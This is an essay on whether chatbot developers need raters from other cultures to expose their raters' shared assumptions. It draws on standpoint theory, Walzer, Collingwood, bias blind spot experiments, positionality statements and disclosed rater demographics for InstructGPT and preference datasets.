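Dorothy Smith, a sociologist, had described such an occasion in *The Everyday World as Problematic* (1987). Women who worked as sociologists and also ran households moved each day between work and home, and the concepts of their discipline did not fit their lives at home. Patricia Hill Collins made a related argument about Black women in American sociology, whom she called "outsiders within". They had learned the profession's assumptions well enough to use them, but those assumptions did not match their own lives.

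The claim that disadvantaged people notice more is the weakest step. Whether they do depends on the assumption and the group, and people often accept ideas that work against them. Standpoint theorists have a partial answer. Nancy Hartsock argued in 1983 that a *standpoint* differs from a social position. A domestic worker has her position simply by doing that job, but she reaches a standpoint only by working out, usually with others, how her position and the prevailing ideas are connected, and she may never do so. Harding added that people in other social positions can learn to think from that standpoint.

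If this is right, a developer who hires fifty people in Jakarta gets fifty different positions but may not get a standpoint. If they are graduates who rate quickly and alone, using a translated American guideline, their judgements may be much the same as those of the original pool. They would probably find more assumptions if they could compare the chatbot's replies with what their own families would say, and discuss why the two differ. The distinction between position and standpoint also matters in the dispute over positionality statements, since a list of someone's characteristics records only her position.

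Philosophers have also challenged Harding to say which disadvantaged group to follow when several disagree. Poor Indonesian villagers and gay Indonesians estranged from their parents both have reason to question prevailing ideas about the family, but they may question opposite ones. A developer could learn from both groups that the chatbot's advice rests on assumptions, but could not use Harding's argument to decide which group's advice to adopt.

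### Whether outsiders are the only check

Several kinds of criticism seem able to reveal a shared assumption without help from people who do not hold it. If so, a strict version of the claim, that only such people can reveal the assumption to those who hold it, is false.

Michael Walzer, an American political theorist, defended criticism from inside in *Interpretation and Social Criticism* (1987). His model is the "connected critic", who belongs to the society, cares what becomes of it, and appeals to values that its members already hold. Critical distance, he wrote, is "measured in inches". He reasons that:

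1. Powerful people justify their position by appealing to ideals that are supposed to serve everyone.
2. Their practice nearly always falls short of those ideals.
3. Any member who takes the ideals seriously can cite them against the practice.
4. So a society can be criticised deeply without any standard from outside it.

Walzer contrasts two biblical prophets. Amos condemned rich Israelites for oppressing the poor while they kept up their festivals and sacrifices. He knew where his listeners were vulnerable and could invoke laws and a covenant that they accepted. Jonah, a stranger in Nineveh, could only announce that the city would fall.

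A connected critic among the American raters might expose a questionable assumption in the chatbot's reply to the family dispute using only ideals that the whole pool shares. She believes in autonomy, and she notices that the chatbot has decided for the man that his own preferences should come before family peace, when peace may be what he prefers. She doesn't need an Indonesian to point this out, because she probably has a relative who would put up with almost anything to avoid a family argument. But because she criticises the reply in the name of autonomy, she doesn't question the belief that the decision belongs to the man alone. Walzer's method works best where people's practice departs from their ideals, or where two ideals conflict. If nearly everyone holds an ideal and acts on it consistently, the critic has little basis for challenging it.

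Collingwood thought that a group's absolute presuppositions never fit together perfectly, and that the "strains" between them eventually bring about change. Ketner notes that Collingwood explained very little about how this happens. For example, a pool of raters might believe both that a chatbot should respect other cultures and that it should always encourage people to stand up to their relatives. A single case in which these beliefs conflict would be enough to reveal the tension, and it could come from the raters' own country.

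A failed prediction can also show a community, without an outsider's help, that it has assumed something false. If the raters predict that people in Jakarta will find a reply polite, and a survey finds that most people there think it rude, the raters are wrong about something. But a failed prediction seldom shows which assumption is mistaken. In 1887 Albert Michelson and Edward Morley looked for an effect of the Earth's motion through the ether, the medium that was supposed to carry light, and did not find it. Several physicists kept the ether by supposing that moving objects contract. Einstein's theory of 1905 showed that they could do without it.

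Ketner gives a similar example from biology. The discovery of *Archaeopteryx*, a fossil with features of both birds and reptiles, helped lead biologists to ask whether birds descended from reptiles. He suggests that biologists without a theory of evolution would probably have fitted the fossil into special creation. In both cases the community needed an unexpected observation and a member who could imagine an alternative, and it got both from within. Predictions help much less with values, because the belief that a grown man may leave his family does not predict anything that could fail to happen.

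History can show members of a community an alternative that they find hard to imagine. Collingwood thought that physicists had moved from assuming that some events have causes, to assuming that all do, to assuming that none do. A reader who learns this can see that her own community's view is one of several that serious people have held. Raters in Ohio might discover from old family letters that their great-grandfathers asked the uncles before changing jobs. The letter writers did not share the modern assumption, so they are outsiders of a kind, even though they come from the same country and the same families. But reading history will not expose an assumption that the ancestors also held.

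The WEIRD researchers, insiders themselves, used data from living people. The foragers and herders who played the economic games did not criticise anyone's theory of fairness, so insiders can find a shared assumption by studying outsiders' behaviour, without hearing outsiders' views of them. But the researchers needed the outsiders' data, since more games with students would only have confirmed the same norm. Somebody also had to suspect that the students might be unusual before running the games elsewhere seemed worthwhile.

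The claim that only an outside perspective can reveal a community's shared assumptions is false. Insiders can also find them by noticing inconsistencies in their own beliefs, by seeing their predictions fail and by examining their own past. Counting all of these as outside perspectives, because each contains something the shared view had not already settled, would make the claim true almost by definition. The claim would then give a chatbot developer no reason to recruit people from other cultures.

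A narrower and more defensible claim is that insiders have few ways of finding a shared assumption if it leads to no prediction, conflicts with none of the community's other beliefs, and is as old as its records. People who live by a different assumption are probably the best source of help. The belief that a family decision belongs to one man is not obviously of this kind even in America, where many families would dispute it. How many of a rater pool's assumptions are of this kind is an empirical question that cannot be settled by philosophical argument.

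### Disagreement and the question of who is wrong

Suppose a reader in Jakarta does object to the chatbot's advice. A relativist will reply that this shows only a difference:

1. To decide which of two conflicting judgements is mistaken, people need a standard.
2. Each side's standards rest on its own basic assumptions.
3. So neither side can show the other to be mistaken without taking its own assumptions for granted.

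Collingwood held that absolute presuppositions are neither true nor false, because they function by being supposed, and he called asking what evidence there is for one a "nonsense question". *Between ontological hubris and epistemic humility* defends the same reading, on which truth and falsity do not properly apply to the conditions that make knowledge possible. Ketner argues instead that absolute presuppositions are beliefs with a special role, and points out that Collingwood himself glossed "God exists" as "we believe (i.e., presuppose in all our thinking) that God exists". If they are beliefs, some of them could be false. Devanny, in *History and Hermeneutics*, also rejects the common view that Collingwood's *Essay* accepts complete historical relativism.

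Collingwood's best reply may be that people who seem to disagree are sometimes answering different questions. A car stops on a steep hill. A passing physicist explains that a car needs more power to climb than to travel on the level, while a mechanic holds up a loose cable. Both are right, but the driver needs the mechanic, because the cable is the part of the problem that can be fixed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy draws the general lesson that explanations conflict only when they answer the same question. Likewise, American advisers may be telling the man how to protect himself, while Indonesian advisers are telling him how to keep his family together. The chatbot could then ask him which he wants, but doing so would adopt the American raters' assumption that the choice should be his.

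Harding replied that every belief has a social history, but denied that all beliefs are therefore equally good. This distinction works well for facts, such as what "3/4" means in a letter from Jakarta. Gadamer's philosophy, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hans-Georg Gadamer* describes as rejecting relativism, also helps with values. A reader provoked by a text does not have to accept what it says, but she now has a new question, and either her view or the text's may turn out to be better supported.

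Longino would look for a standard that both sides accept. The American and the Indonesian may agree that advice should not leave a man worse off by his own standards, and could then find out what happened to people who took it. Walzer thought that nearly all societies prohibit murder, deception, betrayal and gross cruelty. These prohibitions give outsiders a minimum to appeal to, but not enough to settle most conflicts between local values and human rights standards. If the man's uncle is violent, the two advisers can probably agree that the man should leave. If the uncle is only overbearing, they may share no standard that decides the matter, and the developer will have learned from the Jakarta objection that its raters made a choice, but not that the choice was wrong.

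## Experiments on self-examination and disclosure

Psychologists have run many experiments on how well people recognise their own biases, and a few researchers have recently asked raters to examine themselves while they work. None of the experiments described here set out to find an assumption that every participant shared, so their results are only indirect evidence about such assumptions.

### The bias blind spot

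People tend to see bias more readily in others than in themselves, which is known as the *bias blind spot*. Pronin, Lin and Ross (2002), in *The Bias Blind Spot*, first demonstrated it with 24 Stanford students. The students read descriptions of eight biases, such as taking credit for success while blaming failure on circumstances, and rated from 1 to 9 how strongly they and the average American showed each one. Their mean rating was 5.31 for themselves and 6.75 for the average American.

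Stanford students might be justified in thinking that they reason more carefully than the average American. So the next year 30 students compared themselves with their classmates. The gap shrank but did not disappear (5.05 against 5.85), and it was statistically significant for four of the eight individual biases.

The students thought, however, that they were about as prone as their classmates to procrastinate, to get nervous before public speaking and to underestimate how long a job will take. Pronin and colleagues suggest that people eventually notice these failings, for example when a deadline passes and the work isn't done. They tested the idea on 76 travellers at San Francisco airport. The travellers claimed to be less susceptible than other travellers to biases that people rarely notice in themselves, but not to biases that people usually notice afterwards. But the rarely noticed biases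 were mostly also the more embarrassing ones, and embarrassment predicted the gap between how travellers rated themselves and others better than lack of awareness did (correlations of 0.70 and 0.42). Vanity may therefore explain some of the travellers' apparent failure to see their own biases.

In another experiment, closer to what a trainer does when she examines herself, Pronin and colleagues asked 91 Stanford students to compare themselves with other Stanford students on traits such as dependability and selfishness. Of these, 79 rated themselves better than average. After the students read that 70% to 80% of people do this, the researchers asked them how they would score on the most objective measures available. Of the 79, 24% thought they would score worse than they had claimed, 63% thought their ratings were accurate, and 13% thought they had been too modest. Some in the last two groups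 were presumably right, but surely not nearly all of them. The researchers had described the bias to the students and invited them to admit to it, which is more help than a rater gets when she is told to reflect on her biases.

In the last experiment, 20 pairs of students took a fake test of "social intelligence". The experimenter told one randomly chosen student in each pair that he or she had done well, and told the other the opposite. In 15 pairs, the student with the good score thought the test more valid. These 30 students thought their partner's score had affected the partner's opinion (4.30 on a scale from 1 to 7) more than their own score had affected theirs (3.57). Nearly all of this difference came from the successful students, who thought their partners were making excuses. On a second question, about "self-protective" tendencies, the difference was not significant, so this result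 is fairly weak by itself.

The basic effect has held up well in larger samples. *Agency and self-other asymmetries in perceived bias and shortcomings* (Chandrashekar, Yeung and colleagues, 2021) repeated two of the original studies in three preregistered experiments with 969 people. The samples came from Hong Kong as well as the United States, according to a conference poster of the same title (Chandrashekar, 2019), so the effect is not confined to Americans. FORRT's *The Bias Blind Spot*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists the outcome as mixed. Participants rated themselves one standard deviation less biased than other people, as expected, but also claimed to have fewer ordinary shortcomings, by about a third of a standard deviation. The second result counts against the idea that people are modest about failings they can observe.

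### Proposed causes of the blind spot

The best-known explanation concerns introspection, and if it is right, self-examination could do harm:

1. To find out whether they are biased, people search their own thoughts for a biased motive.
2. Most biases affect judgement without leaving such a motive to be found.
3. So people find nothing and conclude that they judged fairly.
4. They cannot search anyone else's thoughts, so they judge other people by their behaviour, where the bias often shows.

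On this account, a rater who searched her mind more thoroughly would mainly become more confident. *Valuing thoughts, ignoring behavior* (Pronin and Kugler, 2007) supported this explanation by asking people how they had reached their judgments. Participants said they had relied more on introspection when judging themselves, and more on how people generally behave when judging others.

*Hypothesized drivers of the bias blind spot* (Mandel, Collins and colleagues, 2022) tested this explanation and two others in experiments with 1,057 Canadian and American adults, covering 18 biases. The blind spot appeared again for every bias.

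| Participants | Compared with | Scale | Rating of self | Rating of others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pronin and colleagues: 24 students | Average American | 1 to 9 | 5.31 | 6.75 |
| Pronin and colleagues: 30 students | Average classmate | 1 to 9 | 5.05 | 5.85 |
| Mandel and colleagues: 653 adults | Average survey respondent | 1 to 7 | 4.20 | 4.73 |
| Mandel and colleagues: 404 adults | Average survey respondent | 1 to 7 | 4.36 | 4.84 |

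The results gave little support to the introspection explanation. Participants reported relying more on general behaviour than on introspection even when they judged themselves, though by a smaller margin than when they judged others. Those who reported relying more on introspection for themselves had slightly larger blind spots, but this accounted for only about 1% of the variation. A weakness of the test is that participants had to report how they had arrived at their own judgements, which the theory says people cannot observe well.

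Studies of the bias blind spot give developers little reason to expect that more intelligent raters will have smaller blind spots. *Cognitive Sophistication Does Not Attenuate the Bias Blind Spot* (West, Meserve and Stanovich, 2012) reports that students who did better on several measures of reasoning claimed a larger advantage over other people in avoiding bias. According to Mandel and colleagues, that paper also found almost no relation between the size of people's blind spots and how biased they were on actual tasks. Mandel and colleagues' own experiments mostly agreed. People with higher scores on a test of cognitive ability had slightly larger blind spots (a correlation of 0.20 in both experiments), and their lower susceptibility to some biases did not explain why.

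Scopelliti, Morewedge and colleagues (2015), in *Bias Blind Spot*, treated the blind spot as a trait that people have to different degrees. They wrote 27 questions, tried them on 172 American online workers and kept the 14 that worked best together. A person's score is how biased she thinks the average American is minus how biased she thinks she is, averaged over the questions. Scores were consistent across the 14 biases and distinct from intelligence, decision-making ability and self-esteem. People with higher scores paid less attention to advice and benefited less from training against a different bias. If this carries over to raters, those who are surest of their own fairness would also be the hardest for a colleague from another culture to persuade.

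Mandel and colleagues favour a less dramatic explanation. The researchers in these experiments first tell participants that people show a certain bias. Participants reasonably infer that the average person shows it, but they have not been told that they show it themselves. Two patterns fit this account. In the first experiment, 74% of participants gave other people an average rating above the middle of the scale, while only 50% gave themselves one. Ratings of others also varied less than ratings of oneself, as expected if participants were repeating what they had just read.

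Neither pattern is strong evidence. If people rate others as more biased for any reason, more of those ratings will usually fall above the midpoint. Mandel and colleagues did not test whether changing the descriptions would shrink the gap. Their account also does not easily explain the results of the fake test, where each student judged one real partner and could see that partner's answers. They do have one good piece of evidence from the original study, in which students rated a parent about as favourably as themselves. People may be generous to anyone they know well. If raters are equally generous to colleagues, they could miss biases in each other too.

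### From known biases to shared assumptions

All these experiments deal with biases of individuals that psychologists had already identified and described. The participants only had to say whether each bias applied to them. Applying the results to cultural assumptions is an inference.

Part of the inference seems safe. If most people don't recognise themselves in a bias that someone has just described, they are probably no more likely to recognise themselves in one that nobody has described. The results on procrastination also fit. People learn about their failings when they experience the consequences, but a rater who approves of the American advice in the Indonesian family dispute never hears what happened to the family.

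Other parts carry over less well. People don't like to admit to being vain or self-serving, but a rater from Ohio would readily say she believes adults should make their own decisions, and would be puzzled to hear that called a bias. Because the embarrassment that explains some of the blind spot is missing here, people might more readily state a shared assumption than admit to a self-serving bias, if somebody asks about it.

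People who miss a bias in themselves can often see it in someone else, so raters could check each other's work for personal biases. But Pronin and colleagues think that people mostly look for bias when someone disagrees with them. People tend to believe that they see things as they are, and that a different view must have been distorted by something. Two raters who share an assumption about families will agree, so neither will look for bias. If an Indonesian rater then disagrees with both, they may well decide that she is the biased one, and the disagreement may fail to reveal their assumption.

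### Raters who examine themselves

Two research teams have asked raters to examine their own position as part of the rating task. In *Label from Somewhere*, Arzberger, Offerman and colleagues (2026) recruited 30 online workers to judge whether two short advertisements were fair, one for a secretarial job and one for beauty products. The workers first stated their ethnicity, gender and ability, and noted how each had affected their lives. After rating an advertisement, they highlighted the passages that seemed fair or unfair, tagged each passage with the parts of their identity relevant to it, and explained why. Five later gave interviews of about an hour.

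One rater had called the job advertisement "very fair", but on reflection she saw that its demand for native English speakers would exclude bilingual people who spoke perfect English. Others admitted they tended to overlook disability, or found it hard to relate to the experiences of ethnic minorities. The study had no control group, so it is hard to know whether the questions about identity helped or a second reading would have done as well.

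Most of the blind spots that raters named were also ones the form had pointed to. It asked about ethnicity, gender and ability at the start, and listed further categories such as class and religion. Raters could add their own, and one added her feminism. Arzberger and colleagues supplied a definition of fairness that included equal opportunities and freedom from discrimination, so raters did not have to say what they thought fairness was. This definition ruled out the view that a fair employer should put relatives or neighbours in need first. The researchers also excluded two people who answered in Spanish, whose answers they could not interpret reliably. That was sensible, but those two people's assumptions might have differed from the others'.

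The nearest example of a shared assumption came from an interview with a rater who had highlighted a passage about women's input without saying whether she approved of it. She explained that she had left this out because women's input was obviously a good thing. Arzberger and colleagues rightly treat such omissions as a source of ambiguity, but the example also shows that a written self-examination can miss an assumption even when the person would happily state it. This one came out because the interviewer asked about her answer. The interviewer may well have agreed with her, so a question from another person can sometimes bring out an assumption even if that person shares it.

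Self-examination was also demanding for the raters, who took an average of 32 minutes to complete the task for two texts. Some found it painful to revisit memories of discrimination or awkward to think about their own advantages. Some wrote very little, including one rater whose entire comment on a passage was "Women".

Munir, Mothilal and Ahmed (2026) ran a larger trial with a control group, reported in *Activating the Annotator*. They paid 104 people to rate the harmfulness of ten social media posts each, from 1 (not harmful) to 5 (clearly harmful). The posts were deliberately ambiguous, such as "There's nothing wrong with wanting your hometown to stay recognizable." About half the raters had direct experience of the topic, for example as migrants. Some raters from each half first read a story about a local conflict and answered a language model's questions about their own lives. The model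 then wrote up their answers as a short first-person account, which they could reread while rating the posts.

| | Without the conversation (44 raters) | With the conversation (60 raters) |
|---|---|---|
| Average harm rating | 2.78 | 3.12 |
| Felt relevance to the rater's own identity (1 to 5) | 2.94 | 3.35 |
| Average entropy of the labels, in bits | 1.88 | 2.05 |
| Agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) | 0.111 | 0.066 |

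*Entropy* measures how widely the raters spread themselves over the five labels. If a proportion $p_k$ of them choose label $k$, it is

$$H = -\sum_{k=1}^{5} p_k \log_2 p_k$$

Entropy is 0 bits when everyone chooses the same label and 2.32 when all five are equally popular. Measured entropy tends to be lower in small groups by chance, and the control group was smaller for the posts about immigration. By the usual approximation, this accounts for only about 0.02 of the 0.17-bit rise. Agreement was already very low as measured by Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for chance. It fell for the posts on religion and gender but rose slightly for those on immigration.

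Raters also changed how they justified their verdicts. In a sample of 24 people, the share of explanations that drew on the rater's own experience, group or knowledge of how such arguments are used rose from 21% to 51%, while the share that appealed to the literal wording fell from 41% to 13%. The change was greatest among people the researchers had not recruited for relevant experience. Many of them drew on something they had not been asked about at recruitment, such as their class or the region where they grew up.

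These results are good evidence that ordinary rating tasks hide differences between raters. Some apparent consensus in a rater pool may come from people who have relevant experience but don't think to use it, and a conversation can bring out their hidden disagreement without adding raters. But entropy measures only differences between raters, so its rise is not evidence that shared assumptions came to light.

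For the posts that dealt only with religion, the average harm rating rose from 2.53 to 3.33 while the spread of labels stayed about the same, so the raters moved more or less together. The conversation may have made them question an assumption that most had been using. They may also have guessed that researchers who ask about experiences of exclusion expect higher harm ratings. Munir and colleagues mention both possibilities for the overall rise, and regard the lower agreement as evidence against the second. That argument doesn't help much with the religious posts, where the spread hardly changed. Without some outside standard, the two averages don't show which group judged better.

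All 104 raters lived in the United States or Canada and spoke fluent English, though they had been born in 23 countries and 49 had migrated to the country where they lived. But the researchers wrote the posts around North American arguments and gave the language model seven themes to explore, including class, race and disability. A rater might have brought up an assumption outside those themes, but the model had no instruction to look for one. Of the 12 accounts by the model that the researchers checked, 5 contained something that the rater's answers did not support.

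After rating, everyone saw up to three *disagreement cards*, each showing a post with other raters' labels and reasons. They then had to write at least 80 words on what in their background had led them to a different reading. This part of the trial most resembles meeting another perspective. Of the 24 people in the sample, 13 explained the difference by their own position (8 of the 12 who had had the conversation and 5 of the 12 who had not). Six instead described a general method of reading, and one simply insisted on the original view. An immigrant said that education, not immigration, had shaped how they read the posts.

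The instructions asked people to look for causes in their background, so it is unsurprising that about half found some, and perhaps more striking that many did not. The cards came from other raters in the same study, so they could show a rater only assumptions on which the pool already differed. This stage came last, so the study did not test whether the cards would change later ratings. Using cards written by people in Jakarta would be a much better test of whether outside judgements make raters notice the assumptions they share.

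### The dispute over positionality statements

Savolainen, Casey and colleagues (2023), in *Positionality and Its Problems*, object to the growing expectation that researchers should write positionality statements. They mainly argue that a credible statement is impossible, because the position a researcher describes also limits what that researcher can see. They add that science corrects bias through collective criticism, which does not depend on scientists' biographies, and that drawing attention to people's identities may undermine impartial judgement.

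The first argument holds for only part of a statement. A rater can report that she grew up in Ohio and has never lived abroad, and her upbringing doesn't make this less credible. But she is much less able to report how growing up there affects her judgement of a family quarrel.

Arzberger and colleagues usefully disclose that most of them are white, that their outlook comes from feminism and from Western European universities, and that none of them depends on online piecework for a living. They also write that their backgrounds shape how they think about fairness, but they don't say in which direction. A reader who wanted to correct for the effect would not know whether to expect them to find too much unfairness in an advertisement or too little.

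Soedirgo and Glass (2020), who defend reflexivity, argue in *Toward Active Reflexivity* that researchers too often reduce positionality to a fixed list of identities. They want researchers to keep re-examining their assumptions during a project, record them, and involve other people in the process. This reasonably answers the complaint that positionality statements are empty. But in calling for other people's involvement, they also give up the idea that a researcher can do this alone, and how much those people help with a shared assumption will depend on whether they share it.

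Collective criticism has the same limit. Savolainen and colleagues are probably right that critics find more errors than disclosures do, but as Harding and Longino argued, a community's criticism tends to miss whatever all the critics believe. A disclosure statement could help a little, since it might show that the critics all share a background.

### How much a demographic label predicts

Disclosure is of limited use because a person's background usually doesn't tell others much about her individual judgements. Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Demographics*, trained language models to predict how particular people would judge texts in five tasks. Including people's demographic details in the training seemed to help, but mainly because the models learned the habits of individual raters. Munir and colleagues summarise the result as showing that a person's earlier judgements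 predict her later ones far better than her demographics do. Hu and Collier (2024), in *Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations*, found that demographic and similar variables explained less than 10% of the variation in existing sets of subjective ratings.

Munir and colleagues' own trial provides similar evidence. Raters they recruited for direct experience of a topic felt the posts were more relevant to them, but their harm ratings did not differ reliably from other raters'.

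These findings are a good reason not to guess a rater's opinions from a form. They are weak evidence about shared assumptions, because a label can explain differences between raters only if the raters have different labels. Suppose that American and Indonesian raters differ by 10 points on average in how rude they find blunt replies, and that within each country ratings have a standard deviation of 10. If a fraction $q$ of the pool is Indonesian, the share of the total variance that nationality explains is

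$$\frac{q(1-q)\times 10^2}{q(1-q)\times 10^2 + 10^2} = \frac{q(1-q)}{q(1-q)+1}$$

This comes to 20% in a pool that is half Indonesian, about 4.5% in a pool with 5 Indonesians among 100 raters, and zero in a pool with none. The difference between the two countries is 10 points in all three cases. A developer who studied only the pool with no Indonesians would find that nationality predicted nothing, even though that pool's average might differ by 10 points from that of a pool in Jakarta.

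### How people use what others disclose

Even when a disclosure is clear and relevant, people may not know what to do with it. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, asked people to estimate the value of the coins in a jar they saw only briefly and from a distance. Advisers who had examined the jar more closely gave them suggestions. Some advisers earned more when the estimate was accurate, and others when it was high. In one condition, the estimators learned about this conflict of interest.

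Advisers paid for accuracy suggested about $16.50 on average, those with an undisclosed conflict about $20, and those with a disclosed conflict about $24. The estimators discounted the advice more when they knew about the conflict, but not enough to offset the extra exaggeration. Cain and colleagues suggest that disclosure gave some advisers a moral licence to exaggerate, since they had given fair warning. Others may have exaggerated because they expected the estimators to discount their advice.

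The same three researchers found similar effects in later experiments, published in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011). However, in *Nothing to Declare*, Sah and Loewenstein (2014) found that advisers who could avoid a conflict of interest were more likely to do so if they would have to disclose it.

Only some of this applies to raters. A rater who states her nationality gains nothing by exaggerating American opinions, so the perverse effect on advisers is unlikely to matter here. The benefit that Sah and Loewenstein found doesn't carry over either, because nobody can avoid having grown up somewhere. But it does seem relevant that the estimators discounted the advice poorly even though they had unusually good information. They knew that the advisers wanted a high number, and therefore which way to adjust. A reader who learns that a rater is a graduate from Ohio knows neither the direction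 nor the size of any error.

A deeper problem is that people disclose a category, such as "American" or "graduate", and leave the reader to work out which assumptions go with it. In the earlier Jakarta example, the raters' average estimate was that 25% of adults would find a chatbot's reply rude, when the true figure was 40%. If these raters all disclosed that they were American, the reader would still have to work out how that affected their estimates.

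- An American reader with the same assumption also thinks that the answer is about 25%. She sees nothing to correct and leaves the estimate alone.
- A reader from the second panel, whose average was 35%, thinks the Americans have gone 10 points too low and corrects most of the error.
- A reader who knows Jakarta well enough to expect 40% corrects all of it.

If the developer's own staff are the only readers, they are likely to resemble the American reader and might even trust the ratings more after learning that the raters are like themselves.

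Disclosure is more useful for finding out who is missing from the pool of raters. Because Munir and colleagues published where their raters lived, anyone can see that they all lived in North America and ask whether the results would hold in Indonesia or Nigeria. Readers can notice this by comparing the list of countries with the places where people use the chatbot, even if they have no insight into their own assumptions.

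Such a list works only for categories that somebody decided to record. Munir and colleagues asked about religion only in the group that judged posts on religion, so their figures don't show how many Muslims judged the posts on immigration. A developer could easily add that question, but would be less likely to think to ask whether raters grew up in households where uncles had a say in who took which job, unless someone had pointed out that this might matter.

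## Who the raters and developers are, and how people elsewhere judge the same material

OpenAI published a partial list of this kind for the raters of InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports that the company hired about 40 contractors through Upwork, a freelance marketplace, and Scale AI, which supplies raters. Most of the prompts came from OpenAI's customers, and over 96% of the data was in English. Nineteen of the contractors answered a voluntary, anonymous survey from OpenAI.

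| Nationality | Share of answers | Implied number of people |
|---|---|---|
| Filipino | 22% | 4 |
| Bangladeshi | 22% | 4 |
| American | 17% | 3 |
| Albanian, Brazilian, Canadian, Colombian, Indian, Uruguayan, Zimbabwean | 5% each | 1 each |

OpenAI described its raters as mostly from the United States or Southeast Asia. The nationality percentages fit 18 answers best, so one of the 19 survey respondents probably skipped that question. By nationality, OpenAI's description is true only if Bangladesh counts as part of Southeast Asia, which brings the total to 11 of the 18 instead of 7. Only the three Americans and the Canadian clearly came from WEIRD societies, but 17 of the 19 respondents had a university degree, and 14 were under 35. About half the contractors did not reply, and they may have differed from those who did.

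### How OpenAI selected and instructed its raters

OpenAI wanted raters who were sensitive to the preferences of different groups and good at spotting harmful text, so it tested candidates. They flagged passages that might provoke strong negative feelings and ranked several answers to the same prompt, and OpenAI measured how often they agreed with its own researchers. They also wrote replies to delicate prompts, which the researchers scored from 1 to 7. Finally, they listed the topics or cultural groups for which they felt able to recognise sensitive speech. For legal reasons, OpenAI could not choose people by their demographics. It used its judgement to make the final selection, with soft cutoffs of 75% agreement on flagging, 75% agreement on ranking, and a score of 6 out of 7 for the written replies.

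A test like this can select people from many countries who share the researchers' assumptions. Suppose that every candidate agrees with the researchers on 90% of ordinary items. On items that depend on a cultural assumption, candidates who share it also agree 90% of the time, but those who don't share it agree only 30% of the time. If 30 items in 100 are of this kind, the candidates without the assumption will average

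$$0.7 \times 90\% + 0.3 \times 30\% = 72\%$$

and many will miss the cutoff. The successful candidates could still include Filipinos and Bangladeshis, but mainly those who judge these items as the researchers do. If only 10 items in 100 are of this kind, the same candidates average 84% and mostly pass. So the effect depends on what was in the test.

The little evidence available doesn't suggest that screening made the raters unusually alike. OpenAI also hired a separate group from the same suppliers without screening them, and these raters agreed with each other 77.3% of the time, compared with 72.6% for the screened group. Both groups preferred InstructGPT's answers to those of GPT-3, the model it was built from, about equally often. This suggests that the preference wasn't peculiar to the screened raters, but it is a weak test for shared assumptions. InstructGPT was much better at doing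 what users asked, and people from almost any culture would probably prefer that.

Both groups also relied on OpenAI's researchers, who wrote the instructions, revised them during the project and answered questions about difficult cases in a shared chat room. The researchers told raters to put helpfulness first while collecting the training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. Raters of other nationalities would have received the same instructions.

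The instructions show that the researchers had thought about some of their own assumptions. They reminded raters that "football" should not mean American football and that "the president" is not necessarily the American one. For borderline cases, they suggested that raters ask which answer they would rather receive from a customer assistant who was trying to help. This asks the rater to imagine herself as an individual customer. In the Indonesian family dispute, she would consider which answer she would like to hear, and perhaps not what her uncles would think of that answer.

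Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that their procedure matched the model to the preferences of a specific group, mostly their raters and researchers, and not to "human values" in a broader sense.

### What later records disclose

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) compares three datasets that developers have released for others to use. Anthropic's HH (2022) contains ratings of helpfulness and harmlessness. PRISM (2024) contains conversations about contested topics that the participants chose themselves. Meta released the third, Community Alignment, in 2025.

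| | HH | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raters | 115 | 1,500 | 3,603 |
| Comparisons | 169,352 | 27,172 | 233,319 |
| Comparisons not in English | 0% | 1% | 66% |
| Countries with a sample balanced by age, gender and ethnicity | None | United States, United Kingdom | United States, France, Italy, Brazil, India |
| Raters per prompt | 1 | 1 | At least 10 for 2,582 prompts |

Most of the HH ratings came from 28 of the 115 people. The dataset doesn't identify which rater made each choice, so nobody can use it to compare groups of raters. PRISM links choices to people, but each prompt had only one rater, so it can't show how two populations judge the same answer. Community Alignment can show this, at least for the prompts with ten or more raters. Meta disclosed that it paid these raters between $28 and $90 an hour, depending on their country and education, and gave them training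 and attention tests.

These records cover a model from 2022 and research datasets. They do not identify the people who rate answers for the current versions of ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, the expert contractors who judge specialised answers, or the people who wrote the principles. To check a current rater pool for missing populations, an outsider would need at least the raters' countries, languages and education, and how many judgements each group supplied. A count of people can be misleading if a few of them supply most of the judgements, as in HH.

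### From raters to staff

When developers use AI graders and written principles, influence moves from the raters to the developers' staff. If 40 raters apply the same guideline, each interprets it slightly differently, and a Bangladeshi rater may read "helpful" in a way the guideline's author did not intend. An AI grader applies much the same interpretation to every comparison, and staff choose the grader, write its instructions and decide which labels to test it against.

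Zhang and colleagues used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to grade which of two answers better expressed a particular value. It agreed with the research team's own labels 80% to 91% of the time. In a later experiment, they replaced the choices of PRISM's 1,500 participants with those of a GPT-4o grader, so that they could compare different sets of answers using the same grader. But a developer that did this in production would train its model on none of the participants' own preferences, however carefully it had recruited them.

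Written principles have an advantage over a rater pool's unwritten habits, because outsiders can read them if the developer publishes them. An Indonesian who reads Anthropic's constitution can object to a particular sentence. She may find it harder to object to an assumption the writers left unstated because it did not occur to them that anyone would disagree.

The staff of AI companies do not fit the WEIRD label neatly. Many researchers in American companies were born in China, India or other countries outside the West and came for a degree or a job. Research teams that disclose their backgrounds give an idea of the mixture. In *WEIRD FAccTs*, Septiandri, Constantinides and colleagues (2023) describe themselves as men from Indonesia, Cyprus, Iran and Italy who work in the United Kingdom. In *NLPositionality*, Santy, Liang and colleagues (2023) write that they come from Belgium, Switzerland,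 France, Germany, India and the United States, and that they all live in the United States. They add that they know about the harms of biased language technology mostly from research rather than personal experience.

A colleague who grew up in Indonesia would probably catch more of a chatbot's mistakes about *malu* than a colleague from Ohio. But she has probably spent years at universities and in a profession with its own idea of good advice, and she is far more educated than most Indonesians. A company with staff from 50 countries could still have few people who left school at 15 or who live with their grandparents. Judging how serious this is would require counts of where staff grew up and studied, with separate figures for those who write the guidelines, and two teams' statements cannot provide these.

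### Whom researchers study

Developers also rely on published research about how people respond to computers, and most of its participants live in Western countries. Septiandri and colleagues examined 416 papers published between 2018 and 2022 at FAccT, the leading conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in AI. Of these, 128 used data about people whose countries could be identified. All the participants came from Western countries in 84% of those 128 papers, and all came from the United States in 63%.

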